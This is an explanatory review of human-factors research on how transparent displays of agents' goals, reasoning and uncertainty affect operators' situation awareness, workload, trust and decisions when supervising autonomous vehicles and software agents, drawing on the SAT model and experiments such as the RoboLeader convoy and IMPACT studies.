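# Display transparency and operator ability in supervising groups of autonomous agents

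## Supervising a group of agents through a display

Display transparency is information on a screen about what autonomous agents are doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. In this research, an agent is software or a robot that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal with some independence. One person, the operator, may supervise several vehicles, a swarm of drones or a team of software agents, often through a single display, and can accept, reject or change what they do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked for more than a decade whether more information about the agents helps the operator notice more and decide better. They have also asked whether people with good spatial skills or long experience of video games benefit more than others.

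*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical experiment, run at the US Army Research Laboratory. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: the participant's own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. The convoy followed a planned route on a map. Icons marked possible trouble ahead, such as dense fog, congested traffic or a threat, and text messages from a commander confirmed or cancelled those warnings. As the convoy neared a marked area, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a different road. The operator had 15 seconds to acknowledge the recommendation, and the simulation then paused until the operator either accepted it or kept the convoy on its original road. Two of every six recommendations were wrong. Throughout, the operator also had to watch camera feeds for hostile people and answer questions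 from command. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units.

Suppose an icon marks fog on the planned road, but the commander has since reported that the fog has lifted. RoboLeader still recommends a detour. To have good reason to reject the recommendation, the operator has to notice both the icon and the message, understand that the message removes the reason for the detour, and predict that the convoy will get through safely on the planned road. A lapse at any of these steps can lead to the same click on "accept", which is one reason researchers try to measure what operators know as well as what they do.

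RoboLeader makes suggestions and the human approves them, which Wright and colleagues place fifth on a ten-step scale of automation. The operator doesn't have to plan routes, but is also further removed from events, which earlier studies that they review link to poorer awareness. Even so, according to Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, US military doctrine requires human supervisors who take responsibility for what such systems do and understand the risks and limitations involved.

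### Situation awareness

An operator's grasp of events is usually called situation awareness (SA). *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels, and most later work follows this account. At level 1, perception, the operator has seen the fog icon and read the commander's message. At level 2, comprehension, the operator has put the two together and knows that the road is clear. At level 3, projection, the operator expects the convoy to pass without trouble if it stays on course. Each level depends on the one below it, so an operator who never read the message has no good way to work out that the detour is pointless. Awareness also takes time to build. Endsley names attention and working memory (the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them) as critical limits on awareness, and these limits differ between operators.

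Situation awareness (SA) has had critics from early on. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, recounts the objections that SA is only a label for a mixture of mental processes and that its division into three levels misrepresents how people keep up with a changing scene. All 14 reviews nevertheless refer to Endsley's levels, and the experiments on transparency largely assume them.

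### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes what a display should contain to support each of the three levels of awareness. Its scheme, now known as the SAT model, sorts information about an agent into three levels of its own.

SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the convoy, these are the position and condition of each vehicle, the destination, and the proposed detour, perhaps shown as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. SAT level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it, such as the report of fog on the planned road and the no-fly zone or fuel limit that ruled out a shorter detour. SAT level 3 adds predictions and their uncertainty, such as the arrival time by the new road, the likelihood of getting through, and a band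 around the projected path that widens where the forecast is less certain.

With level 1 alone, the operator in the fog case has little to check the recommendation against. Level 2 adds a stated reason, which the operator can compare with the commander's message. Chen and colleagues describe a similar benefit for a planner that assigns several vehicles to tasks. The display could draw a vehicle larger the sooner it can arrive, and fainter the less its equipment suits the job. An operator could then quickly see why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. These are design arguments, and experiments would have to test whether real operators use such cues.

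Endsley's levels describe what the operator knows about the whole situation, while the SAT levels describe what the screen shows about the agent. An operator might follow RoboLeader's reasoning perfectly and still miss a gunman on the camera feed. The SAT levels also need not build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning in between.

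Of the model's three main sources, Endsley's theory supplied the structure, and the belief-desire-intention approach to building software agents supplied much of the content. In that approach, an agent's "beliefs" are the information it holds about the world, its "desires" are its goals, and its "intentions" are the plans it has committed to. These words come from psychology but refer to parts of a program. Cha and colleagues place desires and intentions at SAT level 1 and beliefs at level 2.

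The purpose of making displays transparent comes from research on trust in automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust depends on what an automated system is for, how it works and how well it performs, and Lee later proposed that displays show all of this, along with its history, in simplified form. The aim is for trust to match reliability, since people who trust a system too much accept its errors and people who trust it too little ignore its good advice. Chen and colleagues state that transparency should sometimes lower trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should rely on it less. An increase in trust during an experiment is therefore not enough to show that the display worked.

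*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the model to design their displays. A later version of the model, in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), extended it to transparency in both directions between human and agent.

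The boundaries between the levels are not sharp, though. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They treat an out-of-date weather report as a limitation to show at level 3. Wright and colleagues, however, in an experiment about level 2, added the age of RoboLeader's information as a further detail of its reasoning. Two studies of "level 2 transparency" may therefore have displayed rather different information, and van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that complained of this inconsistency.

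### On the screen or in the head

Researchers do not agree on what transparency is. Some use the word for something the system provides, and others for the understanding an operator ends up with; Wright and colleagues cite several papers on each side. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, found that earlier authors had defined it as a communication, a process, a method, a mechanism, a property, an emergent characteristic, an explanation and a quality of an interface. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that in the remote control of robots, "transparent" equipment is equipment the operator does not notice and so sees through to the scene beyond. This is nearly the opposite of the meaning in work on supervising agents, where transparency is about seeing into the equipment.

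Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of an interface, namely its capacity to support the operator's comprehension. This definition places transparency mainly in the display but also makes it depend partly on the operator. Wright and colleagues adopt the definition, yet elsewhere in the same work they write that the operator's knowledge and understanding combine to create transparency.

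If transparency is defined as the operator's understanding, the claim that transparency improves understanding is true by definition. Defining transparency as a feature of the display makes the claim testable. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) treats transparency as something the designer controls, and adds that it does not guarantee awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. This definition seems more useful for interpreting experiments, because an experimenter can control what appears on the screen but can only measure what the operator understands from it.

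### Measuring awareness

The most direct measure of situation awareness (SA) is the SA probe, a question about the situation that has a right answer. Roundtree and colleagues had each participant supervise four "collectives," each a group of 200 simulated drones searching for the best site to occupy. One level 1 probe was "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" At level 2, participants had to identify which collective had reached majority support for a given target, and at level 3, they had to predict whether support for a target would decrease. Wright and colleagues gave 18 probes in each mission, six at each level, and disguised them as requests from the commander.

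Scores from different studies are not always comparable. At level 2, Wright and colleagues asked about the reasons behind the participant's own choices, while the majority-support question is closer to reading and comparing what is on the screen. The number of questions also matters. Roundtree and colleagues asked three level 3 questions, so one lucky guess could move a participant's score by 33 percentage points.

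Both studies also asked their questions while the task was running, with the display still available, whereas in a freeze probe the experimenter stops the simulation without warning and then questions the operator. A correct answer could therefore mean that the operator already knew the fact, or only that they could find it quickly. Finding it quickly is good enough for some purposes, but it is weaker evidence of awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that the best-known freeze method detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for the best-known method that asks questions during the task.

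A cheaper approach is to ask operators how aware they felt. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has three parts: how well the operator understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of the operator's attention (D), and how much attention the operator had to give (S). The score is

SART = U − (D − S).

On the seven-point scales that Roundtree and colleagues used, an operator who answers 5 to everything scores 5. If that operator understands no more but feels more alert and rates the supply of attention at 7, the score rises to 7. Two of the score's three parts concern attention, and none measures whether the operator was right.

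Self-rated awareness therefore often differs from tested awareness. Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. SART scores do correlate with reported workload, and other self-ratings of awareness correlate with confidence. People whose task went well may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. An operator who missed the commander's message does not know that it was sent. Self-ratings are still useful as a record of how a display felt to use, but when they conflict with probe scores, the probe scores are better evidence of what the operator knew.

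### Measuring workload and decisions

Workload is the demand a task places on the operator. Chen and colleagues expected it to rise with transparency because operators have more to read, although a display that calculates the chances of success can save them some work. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, then compare the six in pairs and choose which mattered more. These choices determine each rating's weight in the overall score. Wright and colleagues gave the questionnaire once, after three missions of about half an hour each, and also used eye tracking, since pupils tend to widen as mental effort rises.

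Workload and situation awareness are related but separate. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task where people operated unmanned vehicles to carry out an inspection. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes a curve on which performance peaks at moderate workload and people make more errors when they are overloaded or bored.

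Chen and colleagues score decisions using four terms from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and refusing it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and refusing it is a correct rejection. They add a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. This could not happen in the convoy task, which offered only two roads.

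Hits and correct rejections need to be counted separately because their total can hide agreement bias, a tendency to accept advice whether or not it is right. Over three missions, each operator in the convoy study received 18 recommendations, 12 right and six wrong. An operator who accepted all of them without looking would make 12 correct decisions. A suspicious operator who refused five of the six wrong recommendations, but also five of the 12 right ones, would make 12 too. The count of correct rejections would show the difference, with none for the first operator and five for the second.

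Decision time is harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues measured it from the agent's alert to the operator's choice, and suggested that a quick response might indicate that the operator had not thought the matter over. But designers also hope a clear display will produce quick responses, so decision times mean little without knowing whether the decisions were right.

Finally, task success is what the people who pay for such systems care about, but it depends on the quality of the agent as well as the alertness of the human, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the operator was paying attention. The drone study measured it by the value of the sites the groups ended up occupying. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Parts of the literature may overstate this link.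 In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting published results by their statistical significance, which inflates the average. Evidence that a display raises probe scores therefore does not show that it improves outcomes.

### Testing the operator

The same studies tested the operators as well as the displays. Wright and colleagues used the cube, orientation, reading span and attention measures described below, and Roundtree and colleagues used the mental rotation test and the gaming scale.

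| Trait | What the participant does | What the score captures |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | Judges the orientation of three-dimensional objects; scored 0 to 24 | Turning an object in the mind |
| Spatial visualisation | Decides whether two cubes could be the same cube, rotated; 42 pairs in six minutes | Speed and accuracy at the same kind of mental turning |
| Spatial orientation | Answers 32 computerised questions about orientation in a three-dimensional world | Working out where one is and which way one faces |
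| Working memory | Judges whether sentences make sense while memorising letters shown between them | Holding information while doing something else |
| Attentional control | Answers 20 questions about focusing and shifting attention | The participant's own view of that ability |
| Gaming | Rates own video-game proficiency from 1 to 7 | Self-assessed skill |

Spatial ability here covers at least two skills, mentally rotating a cube and imagining oneself in a scene. The second looks closer to what a convoy operator does when matching a camera view to a point on the map, so a finding about one skill need not hold for the other. The scoring rules also mix speed with accuracy. On the cube test, a person who answers all 21 pairs in one part and gets 14 right earns the same score as a person who answers only 14 and gets them all right. The orientation test divides average response time by the number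 of correct answers, so a lower score is better.

The attention and gaming measures have the usual weakness of self-reports. A participant who reports a 6 for gaming may have quick hands, long practice at reading busy screens, or just a good opinion of themselves, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. Theories differ on how any of the traits might change the value of a transparent display.

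The results also depend on how researchers use the scores. Wright and colleagues split participants at the median into "high" and "low" groups on each trait. Working-memory scores in their first experiment ran from 5 to 51 with a median of 32.5, so a score of 32 counted as low, just as a score of 5 did, while a score of 33 counted as high. The experiment had 60 participants, 20 for each of three versions of the agent's messages. Splitting them again by ability leaves groups of about ten, small enough that a few unusual people can shift the average.

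## The case for showing intent, reasoning and predictions

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 paper from the group that developed the SAT model, argues that transparent displays help operators check an agent's plans. An operator often knows things that the agent does not, but can use that knowledge to judge a plan only after seeing what went into it. In the paper's example, an agent plans around three constraints, x, y and z. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that z is unimportant, and can tell the agent to plan again around x and y. Without the list of constraints, the operator might never notice the problem, because a plan built around a needless constraint can still look sensible.

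Predictions give the operator something else to check against what they know. Suppose a planner sends a drone because it is the fastest vehicle available, and predicts that it will arrive in six minutes. The operator may accept the reason but know from a report of strong winds that the drone will take longer. If the display marks the prediction as uncertain, the operator also knows to check it first.

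If the argument is right, operators who check an agent's plans should accept more of the good ones (hits) and reject more of the bad ones (correct rejections). The SAT researchers also argue that showing a less reliable agent's uncertainty can increase operators' trust in it. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that operators come to believe the agent will indicate when it is uncertain.

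### Choosing between two plans

The best-known support for this case is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). A "UxV" is an unmanned vehicle of any kind. In the experiment, college students directed a mixed team of air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. The work supported IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project that aimed to build an agent to recommend "plays", which are templates for jobs such as scouting a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles.

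*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the task. Before each mission, participants watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, two of which mattered. Each message was a patrol report, news of a vehicle's condition or intelligence from the commander. The mission objective then arrived, and the agent offered Plan A as its top recommendation and Plan B as the alternative. Participants compared the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan and chose one, so they never had to devise a plan themselves.

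In three missions out of every eight, Plan A was the wrong choice because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. The experiment therefore tested the kind of error in the x, y and z example, where the operator has a fact that the agent lacks. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays:

- The plan-only display gave a bare instruction, such as a sector search by a friendly boat.
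- The reasoning display added a text box on the factors behind the recommendation, including speed, coverage, the environment and how well each vehicle suited the job. A round graphic called a sprocket showed the same factors as wedges of different sizes and colours.
- The full display added uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle icon turned translucent, and a line of text gave the reason, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

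Bhaskara reports the rates of correct decisions for the two richer displays and the gain from each addition. Subtracting the gains gives the rates for the plan-only display. Weighting the rates by five good plans and three bad ones gives the expected number of correct choices in a block of eight missions.

| Display | Hits | Correct rejections | Correct choices in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
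| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

A participant who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in five out of eight missions. Participants with the plan-only display were right only slightly more often than that, although the messages contained the information they needed to spot the bad plans. With the full display, they accepted roughly one in five bad plans, down from nearly one in two.

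Hits and correct rejections rose together, as the checking argument predicts. Agreement bias cannot explain this, since it would have lowered correct rejections. Response times did not increase, and neither did workload, which Mercado and colleagues assessed with both questionnaire and objective data. They point out that earlier researchers had found drawbacks to transparency. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, for example, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people check an automatic target classifier but also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

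Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so an individual's correct rejection score could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The group averages are more stable, but the data provide only weak evidence about which individuals benefited.

### Reasoning and uncertainty did different work

Adding reasoning raised hits by 11 percentage points and correct rejections by 12. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejections by a further 14 points but hits by only two, which was not a significant change. Bhaskara concludes that reasoning was enough to help people accept good advice, whereas uncertainty encouraged them to question and refuse bad advice.

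This account is plausible. A note that the agent cannot predict how fog will affect speed points the operator to the weak part of the plan, and perhaps back to a message about the weather. When the plan is good, the note gives the operator no reason to change the decision. If operators had become more suspicious in general, hits would have fallen too.

However, operators could also score well on accuracy without thinking about fog or anything else. If uncertainty notes appear mainly beside bad plans, an operator can reject every plan that has one. That may be a good way to use a display, but the benefit would then depend on how well the agent's stated uncertainty tracks its actual errors. It would also fail when an agent was wrong but reported no uncertainty.

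It is also unclear what the full display added. Bhaskara describes the addition as uncertainty information, but the 2018 paper describes it as projections that included uncertainty. If the full display also introduced forecasts, they may account for part of the 14-point gain. A related limitation, which van de Merwe and colleagues found in all 17 experiments they reviewed, is that the displays are cumulative, so each richer version contains everything in the poorer one. Nobody in Mercado's experiment saw uncertainty information without reasoning, and uncertainty information alone might have produced most of the benefit.

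### The replication

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with a redesigned screen. College students again defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles while an agent recommended plans. An area below the map replaced the sprocket and showed most of the transparency information, as text and sliding bars for time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The text gave reasons (one aircraft was the fastest, and a ground vehicle could avoid pedestrians) and forecasts (the aircraft should arrive first).

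The uncertainty statements described what the agent did not know and then what it had assumed in order to go on planning. In one example, the agent was uncertain how long a search would take and assumed that the missing man "will be found quickly". This seems more useful in principle than the fog note, because an operator who has just read that the man went missing in rough country can compare that report directly with the assumption.

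Performance was again best with the most information, and trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. Perceived workload did not rise significantly, but responses were slower. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra material people had to process and describe it as a small loss of efficiency. The delay was probably worthwhile in this task, because decisions improved and the vehicles waited for the operator to choose.

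It is harder to say which information produced the improvement, because the published accounts describe the conditions differently. The 2020 article lists a basic display, a display with reasoning, and a display with reasoning and uncertainty. According to the 2018 paper, the most basic display already included the agent's reasoning, the next added projections, and the fullest added uncertainty. If the 2020 description is right, the study repeats Mercado's comparison of a bare plan with an explained one. If the 2018 description is right, everyone saw the explanation, so the experiment tests only the value of adding projections and uncertainty to it. Bhaskara notes that an early report of the work gave the highest hit rate for the fullest condition and the lowest for the condition with reasoning alone, but omitted the statistics needed to judge the difference.

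The two experiments also differ in which kind of trust increased. In Mercado's, people trusted the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions more with the full display than with the plan alone. They rated its ability to analyse information about the same with every display, which the researchers had expected because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In the replication, trust in the agent's analysis increased instead.

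Uncertainty seems to have been the least popular part of the redesigned screen. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports that transparency helped performance, usability and trust overall, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated a SAT-based screen for managing unmanned vehicles, similarly found that usability appeared to fall when the screen showed uncertainty, even though performance rose and people relied more on key parts of the interface. But Mercado's participants rated the full display as no less usable than the display with reasoning. A designer who followed users' preferences might well remove the uncertainty information, which did most to help Mercado's participants refuse bad plans.

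The SAT group (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) states in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance improved consistently across its studies as agents became more transparent. This fairly describes the evidence the group had on choosing between two plans, but it is too strong for its research as a whole. In the convoy experiments, a further detail about the agent's reasoning cancelled the benefit of the explanation. Later reviews are favourable but more cautious. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the effect promising where people respond to an agent's proposals. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes better use of advice as the typical result, though some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreement.

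### Did operators understand the agent better?

According to the checking argument, people decide better because they understand the agent's plan. Mercado's experiment measured participants' decisions but didn't test whether they understood the plan. Of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness. Its agent was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad, and participants followed its progress on a display while watching the surroundings for threats. After the robot reacted to an obstacle, the simulation paused for questions about the robot's status, reasoning and predictions.

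Participants used four displays. The first showed basic information, and the others successively added the robot's reasoning (its main motive, such as saving time), its predictions, and its uncertainty. Participants were better at answering questions about the robot's future when the display included predictions than when it showed only basic information or basic information and reasoning. They also understood the robot's reasoning better than when the display gave the reasoning without predictions.

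Showing the reasoning by itself, however, did not significantly improve answers to questions about the reasoning. Perhaps an icon for "time" means little until the operator also sees that the robot expects to lose ten minutes. Adding uncertainty to the display did not improve awareness further. Trust showed much the same pattern, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further.

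These results seem to conflict with Mercado's, where displaying reasoning alone improved decisions and adding uncertainty information improved them further. The difference in tasks may explain this. Uncertainty information is immediately useful to someone who must accept or refuse a plan, but of little use to someone who is only monitoring a robot. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require SA probes and plan choices in the same experiment.

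### More agents and different agents

In both plan-choice experiments, the operator dealt with the vehicles through a single planner. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied people who had to deal with more than one agent directly. One agent was an assistant that scored unmanned vehicles on travel time, search time and fuel, then recommended two for a job. Its advice was not always the best, because late information sometimes changed the ranking. The other agent kept a ship on a set path, while the participant watched four readings and decided whether to leave the agent alone, monitor it more closely, or take over partly or fully.

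Twelve undergraduates took part in the first experiment, which varied the number and type of agents while keeping the amount of work the same. Handling two agents at once instead of one at a time raised the average workload score from 39.8 to 48.3 and lowered self-rated awareness on the SART questionnaire from 25.0 to 16.6. Participants also felt more "out of the loop", which means losing track of what an automated system is doing. Mixing the two types of agent increased workload somewhat but reduced awareness only when people handled both at once, perhaps because each type requires its own way of thinking.

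The second experiment, with 22 undergraduates, compared displays at SAT level 1 with displays that added level 2. At level 1 the vehicle assistant showed its ranking of the recommendations, and at level 2 it also showed how it had calculated the scores. The ship's system highlighted abnormal readings at level 1, and at level 2 it analysed them further to help with the diagnosis. The table gives results averaged across the matching-agent and mixed-agent conditions.

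| Measure | How obtained | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Self-rated | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | Self-rated | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Feeling out of the loop | Self-rated | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Accuracy | Measured | 74.5% | 82% |

Every difference was statistically significant and favoured the richer display, whether or not the agents were of the same type. Accuracy is the best supported of the four results. With the richer display, people got about one more answer right out of the 16 tasks in each condition. Xu and colleagues report only a single accuracy rate, so it is unclear whether people accepted more good advice, refused more bad advice, or did both.

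The fall in workload is unusual, since the plan-choice experiments found no change. The likely reason is that the assistant showed its working at level 2, which left participants less arithmetic to do, although they had the scoring formulas at both levels. The ship's system went further and did part of the diagnosis. Some of the benefit may therefore come from extra help with the task rather than from seeing how the agent reached its conclusion. A cleaner test would keep the agent's analysis the same and vary only whether the operator could see it.

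Xu and colleagues recommend transparency as a cost-effective improvement where a person must work with several agents. Their data support this for the tasks they used, but they did not vary the number of agents and transparency in the same experiment. It is therefore unknown whether a more transparent display would have offset the burden of a second agent or added to it.

### Communication in both directions

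In all these experiments, the agent explained itself and the operator decided. In the x, y and z example, the operator also tells the agent to drop a constraint and plan again. The 2018 paper's Dynamic SAT model extends SAT to cover this two-way exchange. In it, the human and agent share their goals, reasoning and predictions, and keep each other informed about their parts of a joint task. The agent therefore displays both its own role and what it understands the human's role to be. The robotic mule's screen was a small step in this direction because it showed what the robot perceived its human squad to be doing.

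The extended model also treats an agent's goals, reasoning and predictions as continually changing one another. In the paper's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree first determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle predicts. After meeting an obstruction on the way, it uses that experience to choose a clear route to the sign. It then gets stuck in mud. Because its position no longer matches its prediction, it makes a new plan in which the immediate goal is to get free. An explanation on the screen can become outdated at any of these points.

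The human can intervene anywhere in this cycle by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the forecast. An operator who knew about the mud could have mentioned it before the vehicle set off. The researchers therefore want each part of a transparent display to accept input, so that the operator can, for instance, remove a listed constraint or lower its priority. The IMPACT project's interfaces for trained military personnel already let operators revise constraints and ask for more of the rationale behind a plan. For the students' simulation, the researchers suggested a chat box, which they thought would require either extensive training for the human or a robust command of natural language in the agent.

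Two-way communication might also prevent information overload, since operators could ask for what they need instead of reading everything. The 2018 paper offers this as a hypothesis, and none of the experiments it reviews tested it. It does cite evidence that poor advice needs a remedy. Smith, McCoy and Layton found in 1997 that when a flight-planning system made a poor recommendation, 36% of the people who saw it before exploring on their own went on to choose it. But operators can also make a plan worse by correcting the agent, for example by telling it that z is unimportant when it isn't, and composing instructions takes additional time.

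### Time to read and the means to check

The case for transparency depends on operators having time to read the display. Mercado's participants received their messages before the mission objective, so they already had most of the relevant facts when they turned to the plans. The slower responses in the replication did no harm because a few seconds' delay did not matter in that task, but it might matter if a vehicle were heading towards a hazard. Bhaskara observed in 2017 that nobody had tested the SAT researchers' suggestion of leaving out the reasoning when time is short, and called for research on whether time pressure or extra workload would weaken the benefit of transparency.

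To test a plan against the displayed information, operators also need some knowledge that the agent did not use. Participants in the plan-choice task had this knowledge because the agent's errors came from facts outside its calculation, and they had received messages containing such facts. The explanations in Mercado's experiment were also always accurate. If an agent recommends a vehicle because a faulty sensor reports a full tank, the display will make a bad plan look justified, and an operator with no other information about the fuel will have no grounds to reject it.

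## The case that added information can mislead operators

Explanations can do harm even when no sensor is faulty. Extra text takes time to read, which an operator with other duties may not have. The operator may also not know what to do with a new detail. An agent that lists its reasons can look competent even when those reasons are bad, which may discourage the operator from checking them.

The group that developed the SAT model also looked for such effects. Before the convoy experiments, Wright and colleagues predicted that stating the agent's reason would make operators less complacent, meaning less likely to accept the agent's advice when it is wrong, and that adding further detail would make them more complacent again. They based this on research on stress, in which performance often improves as demands rise and then declines once they become too great.

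### The two convoy experiments

Both experiments used the convoy task, with 18 recommendations, six of them wrong, and three groups of 20 participants. The researchers recruited participants through the University of Central Florida and assigned them to groups at random. Participants were about 21 on average, and they trained for about an hour and a half before two hours of testing. The researchers sent home five other people who fell asleep.

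Within each experiment, the groups differed only in RoboLeader's messages. Bhaskara quotes the wording from experiment 1, and Wright and colleagues give the example from experiment 2, in which IED stands for improvised explosive device.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "Change to convoy path recommended" | A similar bare notice |
| Reason | Adds "Activity in area: Dense Fog" | Lists each hazard with its weight in the decision: potential IED (high), potential sniper (medium), dense fog (low) |
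| Reason and time | Adds "Time of Report: 1 [h]" | Adds a time to each hazard: one, two and four hours |

The map also differed between the experiments. In experiment 1 it showed hazards only on the planned road, and participants knew nothing about the detour except the experimenters' assurance that it was at least as safe. In experiment 2 it showed hazards on both roads. In both experiments, the icons and the commander's messages gave participants enough information to judge every recommendation without RoboLeader's help.

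The table gives the average for each group. A wrong acceptance means taking a detour the operator should have refused, and a wrong rejection means refusing one the operator should have taken.

| Measure | Exp. 1: no reason | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason and time | Exp. 2: no reason | Exp. 2: reason | Exp. 2: reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
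| Wrong rejections (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Route score (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

The route score counts all correct decisions. In experiment 1, the published scores and errors do not quite add up to 18.

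### Why a reason helped

Participants in experiment 1 who were shown no reason for the recommendations accepted more than half of the bad ones, about as many as they would have by guessing. Showing a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds. It did not significantly increase wrong rejections, so participants had not just become more suspicious of every recommendation. Of the eight participants who accepted all six bad recommendations, six were in the group that was shown no reason.

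This improvement took no extra time, and neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye tracking showed a reliable increase in effort. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing the reason made participants more confident about overriding the agent. Participants could probably also tell from the reason which of the commander's messages to recall.

The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions and gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings. Its trust ratings averaged 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 in the group that saw no reason and 61.6 in the group that saw both the reason and the time. Usability ratings followed a similar pattern. This partly supports the worry that information can make an agent look better than it is, since the people who also saw the time trusted RoboLeader most and accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations as those who saw only the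 reason. But participants took the survey after the missions, and those who had just caught several of the agent's mistakes had good grounds to rate it lower.

### Why the time of the report undid the benefit

The added time showed how long ago RoboLeader had received its information, for example one, four or six hours. Wright and colleagues included it to encourage participants to judge the quality of the information instead of simply responding. They explained what the time meant but not how to use it.

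Wrong acceptances rose from 1.14 to 2.65, a statistically significant increase and most of the way back to the level seen when no reason was given. The overall route score fell, but not significantly, partly because this group also refused slightly fewer good recommendations.

The detail could confuse people. Suppose RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a four-hour-old report of fog. One operator might reasonably conclude that the report is out of date, especially if the commander has since sent an all-clear. Another might think that four hours is fairly recent, or assume that the agent has already allowed for the report's age. Wright and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity encouraged participants to defer to the agent.

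The spread of results fits this account. Wrong acceptances varied almost twice as much in the group that saw the time as in the group that saw only the reason. Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had seen the time. If participants had to invent their own rule for using the information, some may have found a good one while others did worse than they would have without the information.

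Overload is a less convincing explanation, although Wright and colleagues also suggest it. The added information was only a few characters long. The group that saw it reported no more workload than the other groups, and less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only the reason. These low ratings are not evidence of overload, but they do not rule out an earlier stage of it, because people who have stopped scrutinising an agent may also feel less pressed.

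The SA probes did not reveal the problem. At level 1, participants answered questions such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed, and those who saw both the reason and the time did significantly better than those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that the first group was watching the surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. Level 2 scores did not differ significantly. At level 3, participants judged how safe the road ahead would be, and average scores rose from 1.9 without a reason to 3.9 with a reason and 6.2 with both a reason and the time.

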